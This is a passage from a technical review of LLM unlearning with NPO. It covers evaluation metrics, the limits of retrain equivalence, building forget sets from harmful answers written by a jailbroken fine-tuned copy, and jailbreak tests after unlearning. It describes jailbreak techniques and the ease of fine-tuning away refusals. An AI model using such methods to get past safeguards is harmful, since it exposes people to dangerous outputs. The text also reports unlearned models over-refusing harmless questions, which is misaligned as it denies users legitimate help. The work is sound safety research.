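where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, so the exponents turn whole-answer probabilities into per-token averages. If the average is 0.6 for the correct answer and 0.3 for the wrong ones, the ratio is 0.5. A model with no preference between them has a ratio of about 1. The correct answer is a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data.

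Computing the ratio for every forget question under both models gives two lists of numbers. For each list, one can draw a curve of the share of questions at or below each value. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

$$D=\sup_x\big|F_{\text{unlearned}}(x)-F_{\text{retrained}}(x)\big|$$

Forget quality is the p-value of this test, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as $D$ if both lists came from the same distribution. Researchers usually conclude that the distributions differ when the p-value is below 0.05, so Zhang and colleagues, who introduced NPO, count a forget quality above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

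Comparing whole distributions can reveal differences that averages hide. When Fan and colleagues used gradient ascent to forget 5% of the authors, the average truth ratio they report was 0.66, the same as for the retrained model, but forget quality was about two in a billion. Training the model to reply "I don't know" gave an equally poor forget quality. That model declines to answer when asked, but the probabilities it assigns to the correct and incorrect answers still don't match the retrained model's.

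Passing is weaker evidence than failing, though. A p-value above 0.05 means only that the test detected no difference, and with few questions it can miss a large one. For $n$ questions under each model, the 0.05 threshold corresponds to a gap of roughly $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$ between the curves. With the 40 questions about two authors, a model can pass with a gap of about 30 percentage points. The limit falls to about 14 points with the 200 questions about ten authors, and to about 11 with 300, the most that Zhang and colleagues used. So it is unsurprising that some older methods passed at 1% and none did at 10%.

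The result also depends on the choice of answers. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports that forget quality differs greatly between the paraphrased answer and the original. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) still uses the measure and defines it in the same way, and *TULIP* (2026) also applies it to questions about a sales contract between two companies.

### NPO on the invented authors

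In 2024, NPO was a clear advance on this test. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the fictional authors and compared NPO with gradient ascent, DPO and training the model to answer "I don't know", with and without extra terms to preserve other abilities. When 1% of the authors had to be forgotten, NPO's forget quality was nearly perfect. At 5%, only versions of NPO scored above the 0.05 threshold. At 10%, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that passed while keeping most of the model's general ability.

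These figures are from the pass through the data at which each method had its best forget quality. Choosing that pass requires a retrained model, so the comparison overstates how well methods that peak briefly and then collapse would work in practice without one. The effect is smaller for NPO, because its forget quality levelled off after several passes.

The retain loss mattered more as the forget set grew. With equal weights on the two terms, NPO with a retain loss still passed at 20% and 30%, but at 50% its forget quality was only about 0.001. Raising the weight on the retain loss to 5 brought it above 0.05, and a weight of 12 did the same at 90%. Model utility, TOFU's score for everything the model should keep, was above 0.55 in both cases. For all forget sets above 10%, Zhang and colleagues computed the truth ratios on the standard 20 authors only, so the results at 50% and 90% are based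 on a sample of what the model was meant to forget.

Fan and colleagues later repeated the test at 10%, adding a retain loss to both NPO and SimNPO, their version of NPO without a reference model. The last column below shows how much of the correct answer's wording the model reproduced, in order, on questions about authors it was meant to remember.

| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Overlap on authors to keep |
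|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | $3.7\times10^{-15}$ | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| "I don't know" with retain loss | $2.9\times10^{-14}$ | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| NPO | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| SimNPO | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

At 5%, NPO scored 0.79 and SimNPO 0.99 on forget quality, both far above the older methods. But SimNPO's overlap on the authors to keep, shown in the last column, fell by almost half. Model utility does not reflect this loss because it is the harmonic mean of nine scores, three each on the authors to keep, real authors and general facts. Several scores on real authors and general facts rose, so SimNPO's utility was slightly higher than the original model's. A model that has lost this much about the invented authors it was meant to keep does not behave like the retrained one, whatever its p-value.

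### News articles and novels

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) moves the comparison to real text, using BBC articles from after August 2023 and the Harry Potter books. It tests whether a model continues a passage word for word, whether it can answer questions about the text, and whether an attacker can tell that the text was in its training data. It also checks the model's remaining knowledge and how it handles larger forget sets and successive deletion requests.

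The attacker looks at how unlikely the model finds a text, since models usually find their training data less surprising than other text. A figure called AUC measures how well this separates the deleted texts from similar ones that the model never saw. At 0.5 the attacker does no better than chance, and at 0 or 1 the separation is perfect. The leakage score compares this with the retrained model:

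$$\mathrm{PrivLeak}=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

A good score is close to zero. A large negative score means that the deleted text is still too probable, and a large positive score means that it has become suspiciously improbable.

Lee and colleagues found NPO among the most effective of eight methods at reducing both recitation and knowledge of the text, but it often left the deletion detectable, sharply reduced the model's usefulness, and performed poorly with large forget sets and repeated requests. Fan and colleagues' results on the same benchmark, with PrivLeak as a percentage, show how much NPO's results differed from those of retraining.

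| Text and model | Recitation | Knowledge of deleted text | PrivLeak | Knowledge to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, original | 58.3 | 62.9 | −98.7 | 54.3 |
| News, retrained | 20.8 | 33.3 | 0 | 53.8 |
| News, NPO | 2.5 | 56.9 | 108.9 | 37.6 |
| News, SimNPO | 12.9 | 47.1 | 11.9 | 40.3 |
| Books, original | 99.6 | 58.3 | −56.3 | 67.0 |
| Books, retrained | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0 | 74.5 |
| Books, NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | −31.2 | 23.7 |
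| Books, SimNPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | −19.8 | 48.3 |

The news results look like suppression of the wording, with most of the facts left in place. After NPO, the model recited far less of the articles than a model that had never seen them, yet it answered questions about them almost as well as before. On the books, it answered none of the questions, while the retrained model scored 28.9. The negative leakage score also suggests that the NPO model's probabilities still carried some trace of the books, even though its answers didn't.

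More recent papers report much stronger forgetting than NPO's, but often without a retrained model for comparison. In 2026, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to forget the full text of the Harry Potter books and tested it on the MUSE questions. NPO lowered its score from 32.1 to 24.2, SimNPO to 6.5 and their own method, CALIBURN, to 2.1. Accuracy on MMLU, the general exam, fell from 60.5% to 54.8%, 51.8% and 52.2% respectively. With a retain term, CALIBURN scored 0.0 on the books and kept 59.5% on MMLU, which is the best trade-off if a lower score on the books is always better.

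When unlearning is judged against a retrained model, a lower score isn't always better. The retrained model in Fan and colleagues' experiment scored 28.9 on questions about the books, so the right target for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct may be well above zero, and NPO's 24.2 could even be closer to it than a lower score. This is only a guess because the models differ, and nobody can check it without pretraining Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct again. Unlearning studies often differ in this way. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) describes unlearning research as fragmented, and evaluates eight methods on ten metrics within one framework to make results easier to compare.

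### Why the order of earlier training matters

There may also be a limit on how closely some methods can match a retrained model. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines whether one unlearning method can make two models, trained on the same datasets in different orders, forget the same data and behave like a single retrained model. It considers "local" methods, which start from the current weights and use only gradients on the forget set. Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO are local when used without retain data.

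Their proof concerns linear regression with more weights than the data can pin down. Training has two stages, on dataset A and then B or the reverse, and each stage penalises movement away from the weights that the previous stage left. The two orders end at different weights. Both models then undergo gradient ascent, in steps of size $\eta$, on the squared error over $k$ forget examples with inputs $X_U$ and targets $y_U$. Each step adds $\frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^\top(X_U\theta-y_U)$ to the weights $\theta$. Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels the targets, so after $t$ steps the difference between their weights is

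$$\Delta_t=\Big(I+\frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^\top X_U\Big)^{t}\Delta_0$$

Any initial difference along the directions of the forget examples therefore grows exponentially. If it grows by 1% a step, it is about 145 times as large after 500 steps. The two models' predictions on new data eventually differ so much that they cannot both be close to the same target.

The exponential growth depends on the squared error, whose gradient grows with the error. With a language model's log probabilities, the gradient on a token's logit levels off under gradient ascent, and NPO's weight then shrinks it. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how fast language models diverge under NPO, and the evidence for them comes from experiments.

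Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen base models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, in four stages: instruction following, facts about the TOFU authors, mathematics, and refusal of unsafe requests. They made four versions of each model, with the refusal stage first, second, third or last and the other stages always in the same order, so retraining without the refusal stage would give the same model for all four. They then made the models unlearn the refusals, which is the reverse of what a safety team would want but tests the same mechanism.

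The order of the training stages made a large difference. Forgetting was almost always slowest when the model had learned the refusals last. In Llama-3.1-8B, one pass of NPO lowered the average log probability of the refusals by 3.45 when the refusal stage had come third, but by only 0.68 when it had come last. In the two largest models, the effect of unlearning on accuracy in mathematics differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders. Some models with nearly identical predictions at the start diverged within a few steps, so a model's outputs before unlearning do not reliably predict how it will respond.

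A smaller experiment by Yu and colleagues is more directly relevant to harmful answers. They taught Llama-3.2-3B two differently worded harmful answers and a refusal for each of 40 unsafe prompts, in six orders, then used gradient ascent on one of the two wordings. Only that wording became less likely in four of the orders, while both did in the other two. Whether a method suppresses one phrasing or the answer more broadly may therefore depend on training history that the person doing the unlearning doesn't know. The experiment used only gradient ascent, so NPO might behave differently.

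None of this contradicts NPO's success on TOFU, because the version that passed at 10% used a retain loss, and Yu and colleagues exclude methods that use retain data. In TOFU, that data is the set on which the retrained model was fine-tuned, so it contains a lot of information about the target. For knowledge from pretraining, the equivalent would be the rest of the pretraining corpus. Yu and colleagues argue that methods with retain data scale badly because the amount they need tends to grow with the variety of what the model must keep.

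### Knowledge from pretraining

Retraining takes little compute on TOFU because both models share a pretrained base. Zhang and colleagues needed only five passes over a few thousand short question-answer pairs. But a language model learns most hazardous knowledge in pretraining, where the same fact can appear in many wordings and alongside harmless science. Relearning tests have also shown that facts learned through brief fine-tuning are easier to unlearn, so success in unlearning facts about invented authors is weak evidence that the method would work on knowledge of pathogens or explosives.

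The comparison also covers only the models' outputs, so a model can pass whether the harmful knowledge was removed or only suppressed. A failure is still good evidence that unlearning has gone wrong.

For hazardous knowledge, there is usually no retrained model to compare with. Fan and colleagues had one for TOFU and MUSE but not for WMDP, where SimNPO also lost its advantage over NPO. They suggest that removing a capability may be a different problem from removing the influence of particular data. The nearest substitute is a model pretrained on filtered data, which is expensive to make. If the unlearning data are harmful answers from a fine-tuned copy, the filter would have to remove everything those answers draw on.

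## Producing harmful training responses with a fine-tuned copy

NPO needs examples of the text it trains a model not to produce. In TOFU and MUSE, the researchers already had this text because they had trained the model on it. Harmful answers are harder to obtain. A safety-trained model refuses nearly every harmful request, so sampling from the model that will be unlearned would mostly produce refusals, and running NPO on those would teach it to stop refusing.

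Reinforcement learning may suffer from the same shortage. The model writes answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the badly graded ones less likely. *Safe Unlearning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the paper that became *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, conjectures that this does little to make harmful answers less likely, because a model that has already learned to refuse rarely writes one for the system to penalise. The paper points to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was trained with reinforcement learning and on about 100,000 safety examples. Its perplexity on the paper's harmful answers was 3.2, the same as Vicuna-7B's, a chat model from the same Llama 2 family with weak safety training. This training therefore seems to have left the body of the harmful answers about as likely as before.

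### From a seed set to a forget set

A fine-tuned copy gets round the shortage. In general terms the procedure goes like this:

1. Researchers collect a seed set, a small number of harmful questions with harmful answers, usually from a published benchmark.
2. They duplicate the model and fine-tune the duplicate on the seed set until it complies.
3. They put a larger number of new harmful questions to this copy and sample its answers.
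4. People read the answers and replace those that refuse, ramble or miss the point.
5. Each question also gets a refusal, which the original model can write itself.
6. The researchers return to the original model and train it to lose the harmful answers and give the refusals, with ordinary data mixed in.

The copy is not used after the third step. Applying NPO to it would mostly undo the fine-tuning that made it comply, so unlearning starts from the original model, which is also the frozen reference. The loss is a weighted sum of the retain, replacement and NPO terms.

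Most of what the copy writes must come from weights it shares with the original, because a hundred or so examples are far too few to teach chemistry or computer security. If safety training mainly affects the opening of a reply, the copy's answers should also be close to what the original would write once a jailbreak got it past that opening. Suppose the copy gives the first token of a hundred-token answer a probability of 0.9, the original gives it one in a million, and the two agree on the other 99 tokens. The answer is then 900,000 times less likely under the original. This doesn't weaken NPO, because the ratio $r$ starts at 1 however unlikely the answer is, so the loss pushes down the probabilities of all hundred tokens.

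The seed answers could be used directly as training data, but the fine-tuned copy provides more answers, on more questions, in wording that should be closer to the target model's own. The copy probably also picks up the layout and tone of the seed answers and repeats them in everything it writes.

*Why the pairs don't go into DPO.* A question with a refusal and a harmful answer is just the sort of example that DPO takes, and the refusal could serve as the preferred answer. But DPO rewards the gap between the two. Write $r_s$ and $r_h$ for the ratios of current to original probability of the refusal and the harmful answer. The pushes on both answers then share a single weight:

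$$\frac{r_h^{\beta}}{r_s^{\beta}+r_h^{\beta}}$$

DPO's gradient weight starts at 0.5. With $\beta=0.5$, it falls to 0.09 once the refusal has become ten times more likely and the harmful answer ten times less likely. A tenfold fall over a hundred-token answer is only about 2% per token, so DPO has lost most of its weight while the harmful answer is nearly intact. At the same point, NPO's weight has fallen from 1 to 0.48, and a separate refusal loss doesn't depend on the gap between the two responses. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) makes this its main criticism of DPO, which it splits into refusal training and NPO. In early experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that DPO often lowered the probability of the refusals too, and the model answered jailbreaks with nonsense.

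### Two documented cases

The data for *Safe Unlearning* came from a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues didn't fine-tune a copy, but used an uncensored derivative of Llama-3-8B that somebody else had already made and released. It answered 100 questions from AdvBench, a public list of harmful instructions, 20 times each. From the 20 answers to a question, they kept the five that shared the fewest word sequences with the rest:

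$$S=\underset{|S|=5}{\arg\min}\;\sum_{y\in S}\mathrm{BLEU}\big(y,\;R\setminus\{y\}\big)$$

Here $R$ is the set of 20 answers and BLEU measures shared word sequences. The rule avoids selecting five near-copies of one answer. It also favours unusual answers, some of which will be unusual because they are bad.

In the paper's experiments, extra answers per question helped when there were only 20 questions, but made little difference with more. The 20-question run became the headline result because it brought the attack success rate on unfamiliar questions in jailbreak prompts below 10%. With five answers each, 20 questions make 100 harmful training texts, not 20. The main experiments used 100 questions.

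*From Theft to Bomb-Making* used a rebuilt training set. Its 100 questions came from HarmBench, and the same uncensored model wrote the harmful answers, which the researchers checked by hand. GPT-4o wrote the refusals. The retain set was 1,000 dialogues from UltraChat, a public collection of ordinary conversations. No training question contained a jailbreak prompt.

Leaving out the dialogues made the unlearned models much worse at conversation. On MT-Bench, which tests conversation over several turns, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 6.78 out of 10 with the dialogues and 3.23 without them, while Mistral-7B-Instruct fell from 5.55 to 4.13. Scores on MMLU, the general exam, moved by about a point or less in both models, so someone looking only at MMLU would have concluded that the retain set was hardly needed.

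Zhao and colleagues made their own generator by fine-tuning a model on 110 questions and harmful answers from HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, with ten examples from each of its 11 categories. The fine-tuned model then answered 400 other questions. These were the remaining 220 from HEx-PHI and 180 from SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 unsafe instructions, with four from each of its 45 categories. The original, safety-trained model wrote the refusals. People then read every pair and had the models rewrite it where necessary.

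The paper describes the generator as "a copy of the LLM" in one place and "a separate model" in another, so it is unclear whether the two target models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, were each trained on answers from a fine-tuned copy of themselves. If both were trained on one generator's answers, at least one of them was trained on answers from a model that wasn't its copy.

| | *Safe Unlearning* | *From Theft to Bomb-Making* | Zhao and colleagues |
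|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions | 100, AdvBench | 100, HarmBench | 400, HEx-PHI and SORRY-Bench |
| Author of harmful answers | Public uncensored Llama-3-8B derivative | The same model | Model fine-tuned on 110 seed examples |
| Author of refusals | ChatGPT | GPT-4o | Original safety-trained model |
| Ordinary data | 500 questions and answers | 1,000 dialogues | 400 instructions and answers |
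| Main targets | Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B |

Zhao and colleagues used each harmful answer twice. NPO lowers its probability, and the refusal training borrows its opening. They attach the first few tokens of the harmful answer $y^h$ to the question $x$, then train the model to write the refusal $y^s$ from there:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{refuse}}=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y^s\mid x\oplus y^h_{<k})\big]$$

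The symbol $\oplus$ means that one text follows the other, and $k$ is a random cut-off point. This teaches the model to stop partway through a harmful answer, which training on ordinary refusals doesn't. But a random cut often lands before anything harmful has appeared, so the model learns to break off after words that could begin a harmless answer. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this is one reason they saw more refusals of harmless questions.

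The datasets in these papers are small enough for a few people to read in full, which is an advantage over scraping a corpus. The method is also used outside NPO. Zhao and colleagues compare their models with one trained by representation rerouting, which alters internal activations on harmful text, and note that its training data also came from jailbroken models.

### Other uses for a fine-tuned copy

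Some unlearning methods train a copy of the model on the unwanted material but use the copy quite differently. The papers can sound alike because each describes deliberately making a model worse.

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, wanted Llama-2-7B-Chat to forget the books. They trained a copy further on the books and called it the reinforced model. They never pushed its answers down. Instead, they compared its logits with the original's to find out which tokens depended on the books, and lowered those:

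$$z_{\text{generic}}=z_{\text{original}}-\alpha\,\max\big(0,\;z_{\text{reinforced}}-z_{\text{original}}\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Suppose the original gives "Harry" a logit of 5 and "John" a logit of 4, and the reinforced model gives them 8 and 4. With $\alpha=1$, the generic logits are 2 and 4, so "John" wins. After also replacing names and terms from the books with ordinary ones, they fine-tuned the original to predict the resulting generic tokens. The copy therefore helps to write the replacement answer. In the procedure for NPO, it writes the answer to be forgotten.

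Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, use the copy's weights and need no answers from it. Their method, selective knowledge negation unlearning (SKU), first trains a copy to produce harmful responses, then subtracts the change in its weights from the original:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{original}}-\varepsilon\,(\theta_{\text{copy}}-\theta_{\text{original}})$$

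with $\varepsilon$ setting how much to subtract. The catch is that the difference contains only what the copy gained. If the original already held the facts and the copy merely learned to give them out, the facts are in both sets of weights and largely cancel. Subtraction should then make the model less ready to comply without touching much of what it knows. NPO on the copy's answers at least targets the text in which the facts appear.

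Zhao and colleagues also tried the jailbroken model in place of the usual reference model, in a variant of their method that weights each token of a refusal separately. A token's weight depends on how much more likely it is under a safer model than under the reference. They hoped the change would strengthen the contrast, but it made little difference to robustness. Researchers also fine-tune copies during training to simulate an attacker, but they do this to test whether forgetting lasts, not to produce training data.

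### Whether the target should write its own forget set

In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, the generator was derived from Llama-3-8B. This made it closely related to one target model, Llama-3.1-8B, but not to the other, Mistral-7B, which belongs to a different family. It would be useful to know whether this difference matters.

Perplexity offers a rough check, because it measures how well the target predicts the generator's answers before any unlearning. In *Safe Unlearning*, the harmful answers had a perplexity of 3.9 under Mistral-7B, not much above the 3.2 under Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Zhang and colleagues report values between 1.94 and 2.00 for three Qwen2.5 models, from another family, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. These values are low, so the answers were at least not text that the targets were very unlikely to generate. But perplexity can't show whether the targets had learned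 the facts in the answers, because most tokens in an answer are grammar and stock phrasing that any chat model predicts well.

The case for self-written data comes mainly from *From Domains to Instances* by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind ReLearn. Their method, BiForget, needs no fine-tuned copy. For a broad subject, the target model first lists concepts or characters from it, then answers prompts about each one. A second stage uses jailbreak prompts to draw out what the model would otherwise withhold. It also has the model write question-answer pairs and keeps those in which even the least likely tokens have a high probability, on the assumption that the model has memorised them. For single facts, the model rewords each statement.

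They contrast this with the textbook method of Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*. In that method, an outside model, GPT-4o-mini, divides a subject into subfields and expands summaries of them into chapters, so the forget set reads like a textbook. This is cheap and systematic, but the content of the chapters comes from GPT-4o-mini.

Xu and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. Let $g_f$ be the average gradient on the real forget data, which nobody has, and $g(q)$ the average gradient on synthetic texts from a source $q$. If similar texts have similar gradients, then

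$$\lVert g(q)-g_f\rVert\le L\,W_1(q,p_f)$$

where $p_f$ is the distribution of the real forget data, $L$ is a constant and $W_1$ measures how far one would have to move the synthetic distribution to turn it into the real one. Since the target trained on the real data and an outside model may not have, they assume that the target's own texts lie closer to $p_f$, and conclude that its gradient is closer to the ideal one.

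The conclusion doesn't follow, because the inequality only gives an upper bound on each error, and a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error. The error for the target's texts could equal its bound while the error for the outsider's texts is far below its own. The argument also assumes most of what it is meant to prove. That assumption looks doubtful for a model that has learned to refuse, because what such a model will readily write about weapons is not a representative sample of what it read about them.

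Their direct comparison of generators doesn't help much either. On Harry Potter, they measured how far each set of synthetic texts lay from the subject's keyword on a two-dimensional map of text embeddings. The target's own texts were closest, at 14.9, followed by Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 18.0 and Qwen2.5-14B at 19.7. The spread between runs was about 2.8 for the target's texts, so the lead over Llama-3 is modest. A bigger problem is that the actual Harry Potter books lie at 36.4. Since this test of relevance ranks the books well below a model's remarks about them, it probably favours texts that keep mentioning the subject by name.

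The unlearning runs are better evidence. The table gives the results on the MUSE questions for NPO with a retain term, applied to a model trained on the Harry Potter books.

| Forget set | Chunks of 128 tokens | Knowledge of the books | Knowledge to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model, for comparison | – | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| The books | 8,401 | 12.4 | 14.5 |
| Textbook by GPT-4o-mini | 20,806 | 12.5 | 9.3 |
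| BiForget | 4,122 | 12.8 | 20.8 |

The source of the data hardly affected forgetting. BiForget preserved the most other knowledge and used the least text, but all three models lost most of what they should have kept. Without the retain term, every score in the last two columns was zero with every dataset. At least on this task, NPO's side effects were a much bigger problem than the choice of generator.

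On TOFU, where the model reworded the question-answer pairs about invented authors, NPO's forget quality rose a little for every forget set size. When the forget set covered 5% of the authors, it rose from 0.04 to 0.10, crossing the usual 0.05 threshold, and general ability stayed the same.

Xu and colleagues tested three methods other than NPO for unlearning hazardous knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With RMU, the self-written biology texts lowered the WMDP biology score from 71.1% to 26.5%, compared with 28.4% for the benchmark's official texts and 33.0% for the textbook. With the other two methods, the self-written texts lowered the biology score to 29.3% and 24.4%, while the textbook left it at about 60%. For cybersecurity, the official texts lowered the score more than the self-written ones with all three methods, in one case to 27.1% compared with 33.9%.

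Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker grasp of cybersecurity, where it initially scored 47.2%. A model that knows a subject poorly writes worse texts about it. The model still had knowledge to remove, since 47.2% is well above the 25% expected from guessing. But choosing the right answer from four options is easier than producing it unprompted, so a model can have knowledge that never appears in a forget set it generates.

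These comparisons don't isolate the effect of which model wrote the texts, because the sets also differ in length, format and prompting. They do suggest that an outside model is a poor guide to what the target knows in biology. A fine-tuned copy should have the main advantage of self-written data without the refusals. But this remains a reasonable guess, because neither Zhang and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues compared training the same target on a copy's answers with training it on an outside model's.

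### Wrong answers and unknown facts

Small models often produce false answers, and fine-tuning one to answer every harmful question should make it even less likely to respond "I don't know". Some of the dangerous instructions in a forget set are therefore likely to be wrong. These errors matter a lot if the aim is to remove facts, but little if the aim is to stop the model from writing such answers, because a developer wants it to refuse even when the recipe it would give is useless.

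Training against a wrong answer can make the right one more likely. Suppose that at a procedure's crucial step, the target model gives the right ingredient a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.3, with a hundred unrelated tokens sharing the rest. The fine-tuned copy wrote the wrong ingredient, so NPO lowers that ingredient's probability. One step of size 1 on the logits takes the wrong ingredient from 0.3 to 0.11 and the right one from 0.6 to 0.81. Other answers in the forget set may contain the right ingredient and cancel this effect, but the loss doesn't guarantee that they will.

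Reading the harmful answers by hand is unlikely to catch factual errors in them. Zhao and colleagues had people check the pairs for quality and against their safety standards, which tests whether the harmful answers are harmful and the refusals are refusals. Confirming that a synthesis route works would take an expert, and arguably a laboratory. The later tests won't reveal the errors either, because the HarmBench grader that Zhao and colleagues used is instructed to count an answer as a successful attack if the model clearly attempts the task, even if its code contains errors.

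Correct answers that the target never knew cause a related problem. NPO starts at full strength on these as well, which is the weakness that Fan and colleagues found in their GPT-2 experiment. The push on the logit of a token with probability $p$ is $1-p$, so NPO pushes hardest where there is least to forget. These updates can't remove knowledge the target never had, but they do change weights it needs for other things.

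Perplexity limits how bad this can be on average. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and the ordinary mean is never lower than the geometric one, so

$$\text{average of }(1-p)\le 1-\frac{1}{\mathrm{PPL}}$$

At a perplexity of 2, the average push is at most 0.5, and at 3.9 it is at most 0.74. For text with very high perplexity, the limit is close to 1. The answers in *Safe Unlearning* were therefore well below the worst case, although a few unknown names can receive the largest pushes without much changing an average over hundreds of tokens.

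The textbook results on biology look like an example of this kind of mismatch. With RMU, the chapters by GPT-4o-mini cut the MMLU score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 63.8% to 45.0%. The model's own texts cut it only to 62.7% and removed more of the hazardous knowledge. Unfamiliar content may not explain all of this difference, because the textbook set was more than twice as long, and the arithmetic above doesn't apply to RMU, which acts on internal activations. With the other two methods, the textbook didn't always do more damage than the self-written texts.

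A sensible precaution would be to score each harmful answer by its probability under the original model, with the opening supplied, and drop those with very low probability. Scoring the key words separately would be better still. This takes very little compute compared with training. The probabilities would have to come from the original model, since fine-tuning has just made such answers more likely under the copy.

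### What a few hundred questions leave out

Even a perfectly accurate forget set covers only part of what a developer wants to remove. SORRY-Bench's 45 categories are broad, and four questions from each is a small sample. A user could ask about hundreds of pathogens, and about each one in hundreds of ways. In terms of the distinction between untraining and unlearning, the forget set is a sample of the knowledge, and the result depends on how far the effect spreads beyond that sample.

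Unlearning may reduce a model's readiness to answer many harmful questions outside the training set. Zhang and colleagues observe that harmful answers to very different questions share steps, such as disguise or false documents, as well as stock phrases for agreeing to help. Lowering the probability of a hundred such answers therefore lowers the probability of many others. Facts have less in common, and there is no obvious reason why forgetting how to pick a lock should make a model worse at virology. The answers in these training sets also contain far more shared phrasing than specialist detail.

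Xu and colleagues try to say how wide the forget set ought to be. Their ideal set contains the relevant training texts $D_{\text{real}}$ and every rewording of them:

$$D_{\text{ideal}}=D_{\text{real}}\cup\{x'\notin D:\ x'\sim x\ \text{for some}\ x\in D_{\text{real}}\}$$

where $D$ is all the training data and $\sim$ means that two texts carry the same information. This deals with the complaint that an unlearned model still answers a paraphrased question. It works best when somebody can point to the facts in question, as with the invented authors.

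For a whole subject, BiForget approximates the ideal set by generating texts until their diversity, the average distance between pairs of text embeddings, stops changing. A stable average is only weak evidence that the texts cover the subject. If a model writes 1,000 texts about one half of a subject and then 1,000 equally varied texts about the same half, the average doesn't change. The average levels off both when the model has nothing new left to write and when the prompts no longer elicit new material, so it can't show which has happened.

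The form of the questions matters as well as the subject. Zhao and colleagues trained on single questions, and they suggest this is one reason all their methods did relatively poorly against multi-turn attacks. Context is even harder to cover. Zhang and colleagues mention nitroglycerin, which is both an ingredient in explosives and a heart medicine. A forget set that includes only the first use makes the model less likely to produce words that doctors need, and a retain set of a thousand everyday conversations may well contain nothing about angina to counteract this. Adding retain examples closely related to the harmful ones would fix the problem, but in work with WMDP such texts tended to reteach the model what it was supposed to forget.

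### The copy as a hazard

The procedure leaves behind a model that answers harmful questions, along with a file of its answers. How much that matters depends on whose model it is, and for the open models in these papers it matters very little. The uncensored derivative of Llama-3-8B was already free to download before Zhang and colleagues used it, and anyone with the weights of a small chat model can fine-tune away its refusals in a few steps.

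A developer with a closed frontier model, however, has to worry about the copy leaking. A compliant copy of Claude Mythos 5, for instance, would be very nearly the model without safeguards that worried Anthropic, and anyone who obtained it would not have to do the fine-tuning themselves. The developer should guard the copy at least as closely as the original weights and delete it once it has generated the answers. There is little reason to keep it, since the seed set is small and making another copy takes little compute.

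The answers are harder to get rid of, because the developer has to train on them, check them and probably keep them for the next version of the model. If a strong model wrote answers on the most dangerous subjects, the forget set would amount to a manual. A developer could leave out the worst material, as Li and colleagues did with WMDP, or use a weaker model to write the answers, which makes the file safer to handle. But a weaker model gets more of the facts wrong, and its answers match the target's knowledge less closely.

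## Experiments on jailbreak resistance after unlearning

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would normally refuse. People can disguise a harmful request in many ways, but the harmful answers are much alike, so it makes sense to lower the probability of those answers instead of teaching the model to recognise every disguise.

*Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) used gradient ascent on harmful answers. The rate of harmful replies fell almost to zero, but the models mostly replied with nonsense. *Eraser* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) also used gradient ascent, but added random text before and after each harmful question to imitate the padding in a jailbreak prompt. It also trained the model to keep refusing and to retain what it knew about the things named in the answers.

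Later tests of Eraser gave widely different results. *SafeLLM* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports jailbreak success rates of 7.3% to 8.7% after Eraser on three models. *Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 0.3% to 45.1% on four other models, which were trained to specialise in medicine at the same time.

### The Safe Unlearning experiment

The fullest test of NPO against jailbreaks is *From Theft to Bomb-Making*. Zhang and colleagues call their method Safe Unlearning, and its loss has three terms:

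$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[-\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_h\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h\mid x)}\right)\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The training loss combines the NPO loss on the harmful answer $y_h$ with the ordinary prediction loss on a refusal $y_s$ and on the retain set $D_r$. It omits NPO's usual factor of $2/\beta$, but the constant $\alpha$ can make up for that. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as a light extension of NPO and don't claim it as their main contribution. They were more interested in how far its effect spreads.

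To find out, they divided 200 HarmBench requests at random into 100 for training and 100 that the model never saw during unlearning. They then attacked the models, which had trained on no jailbreak prompts, in several ways:

- ten hand-written jailbreak templates, which use role-play, claims of special privileges, restrictions on the form of the reply, or requests split into pieces;
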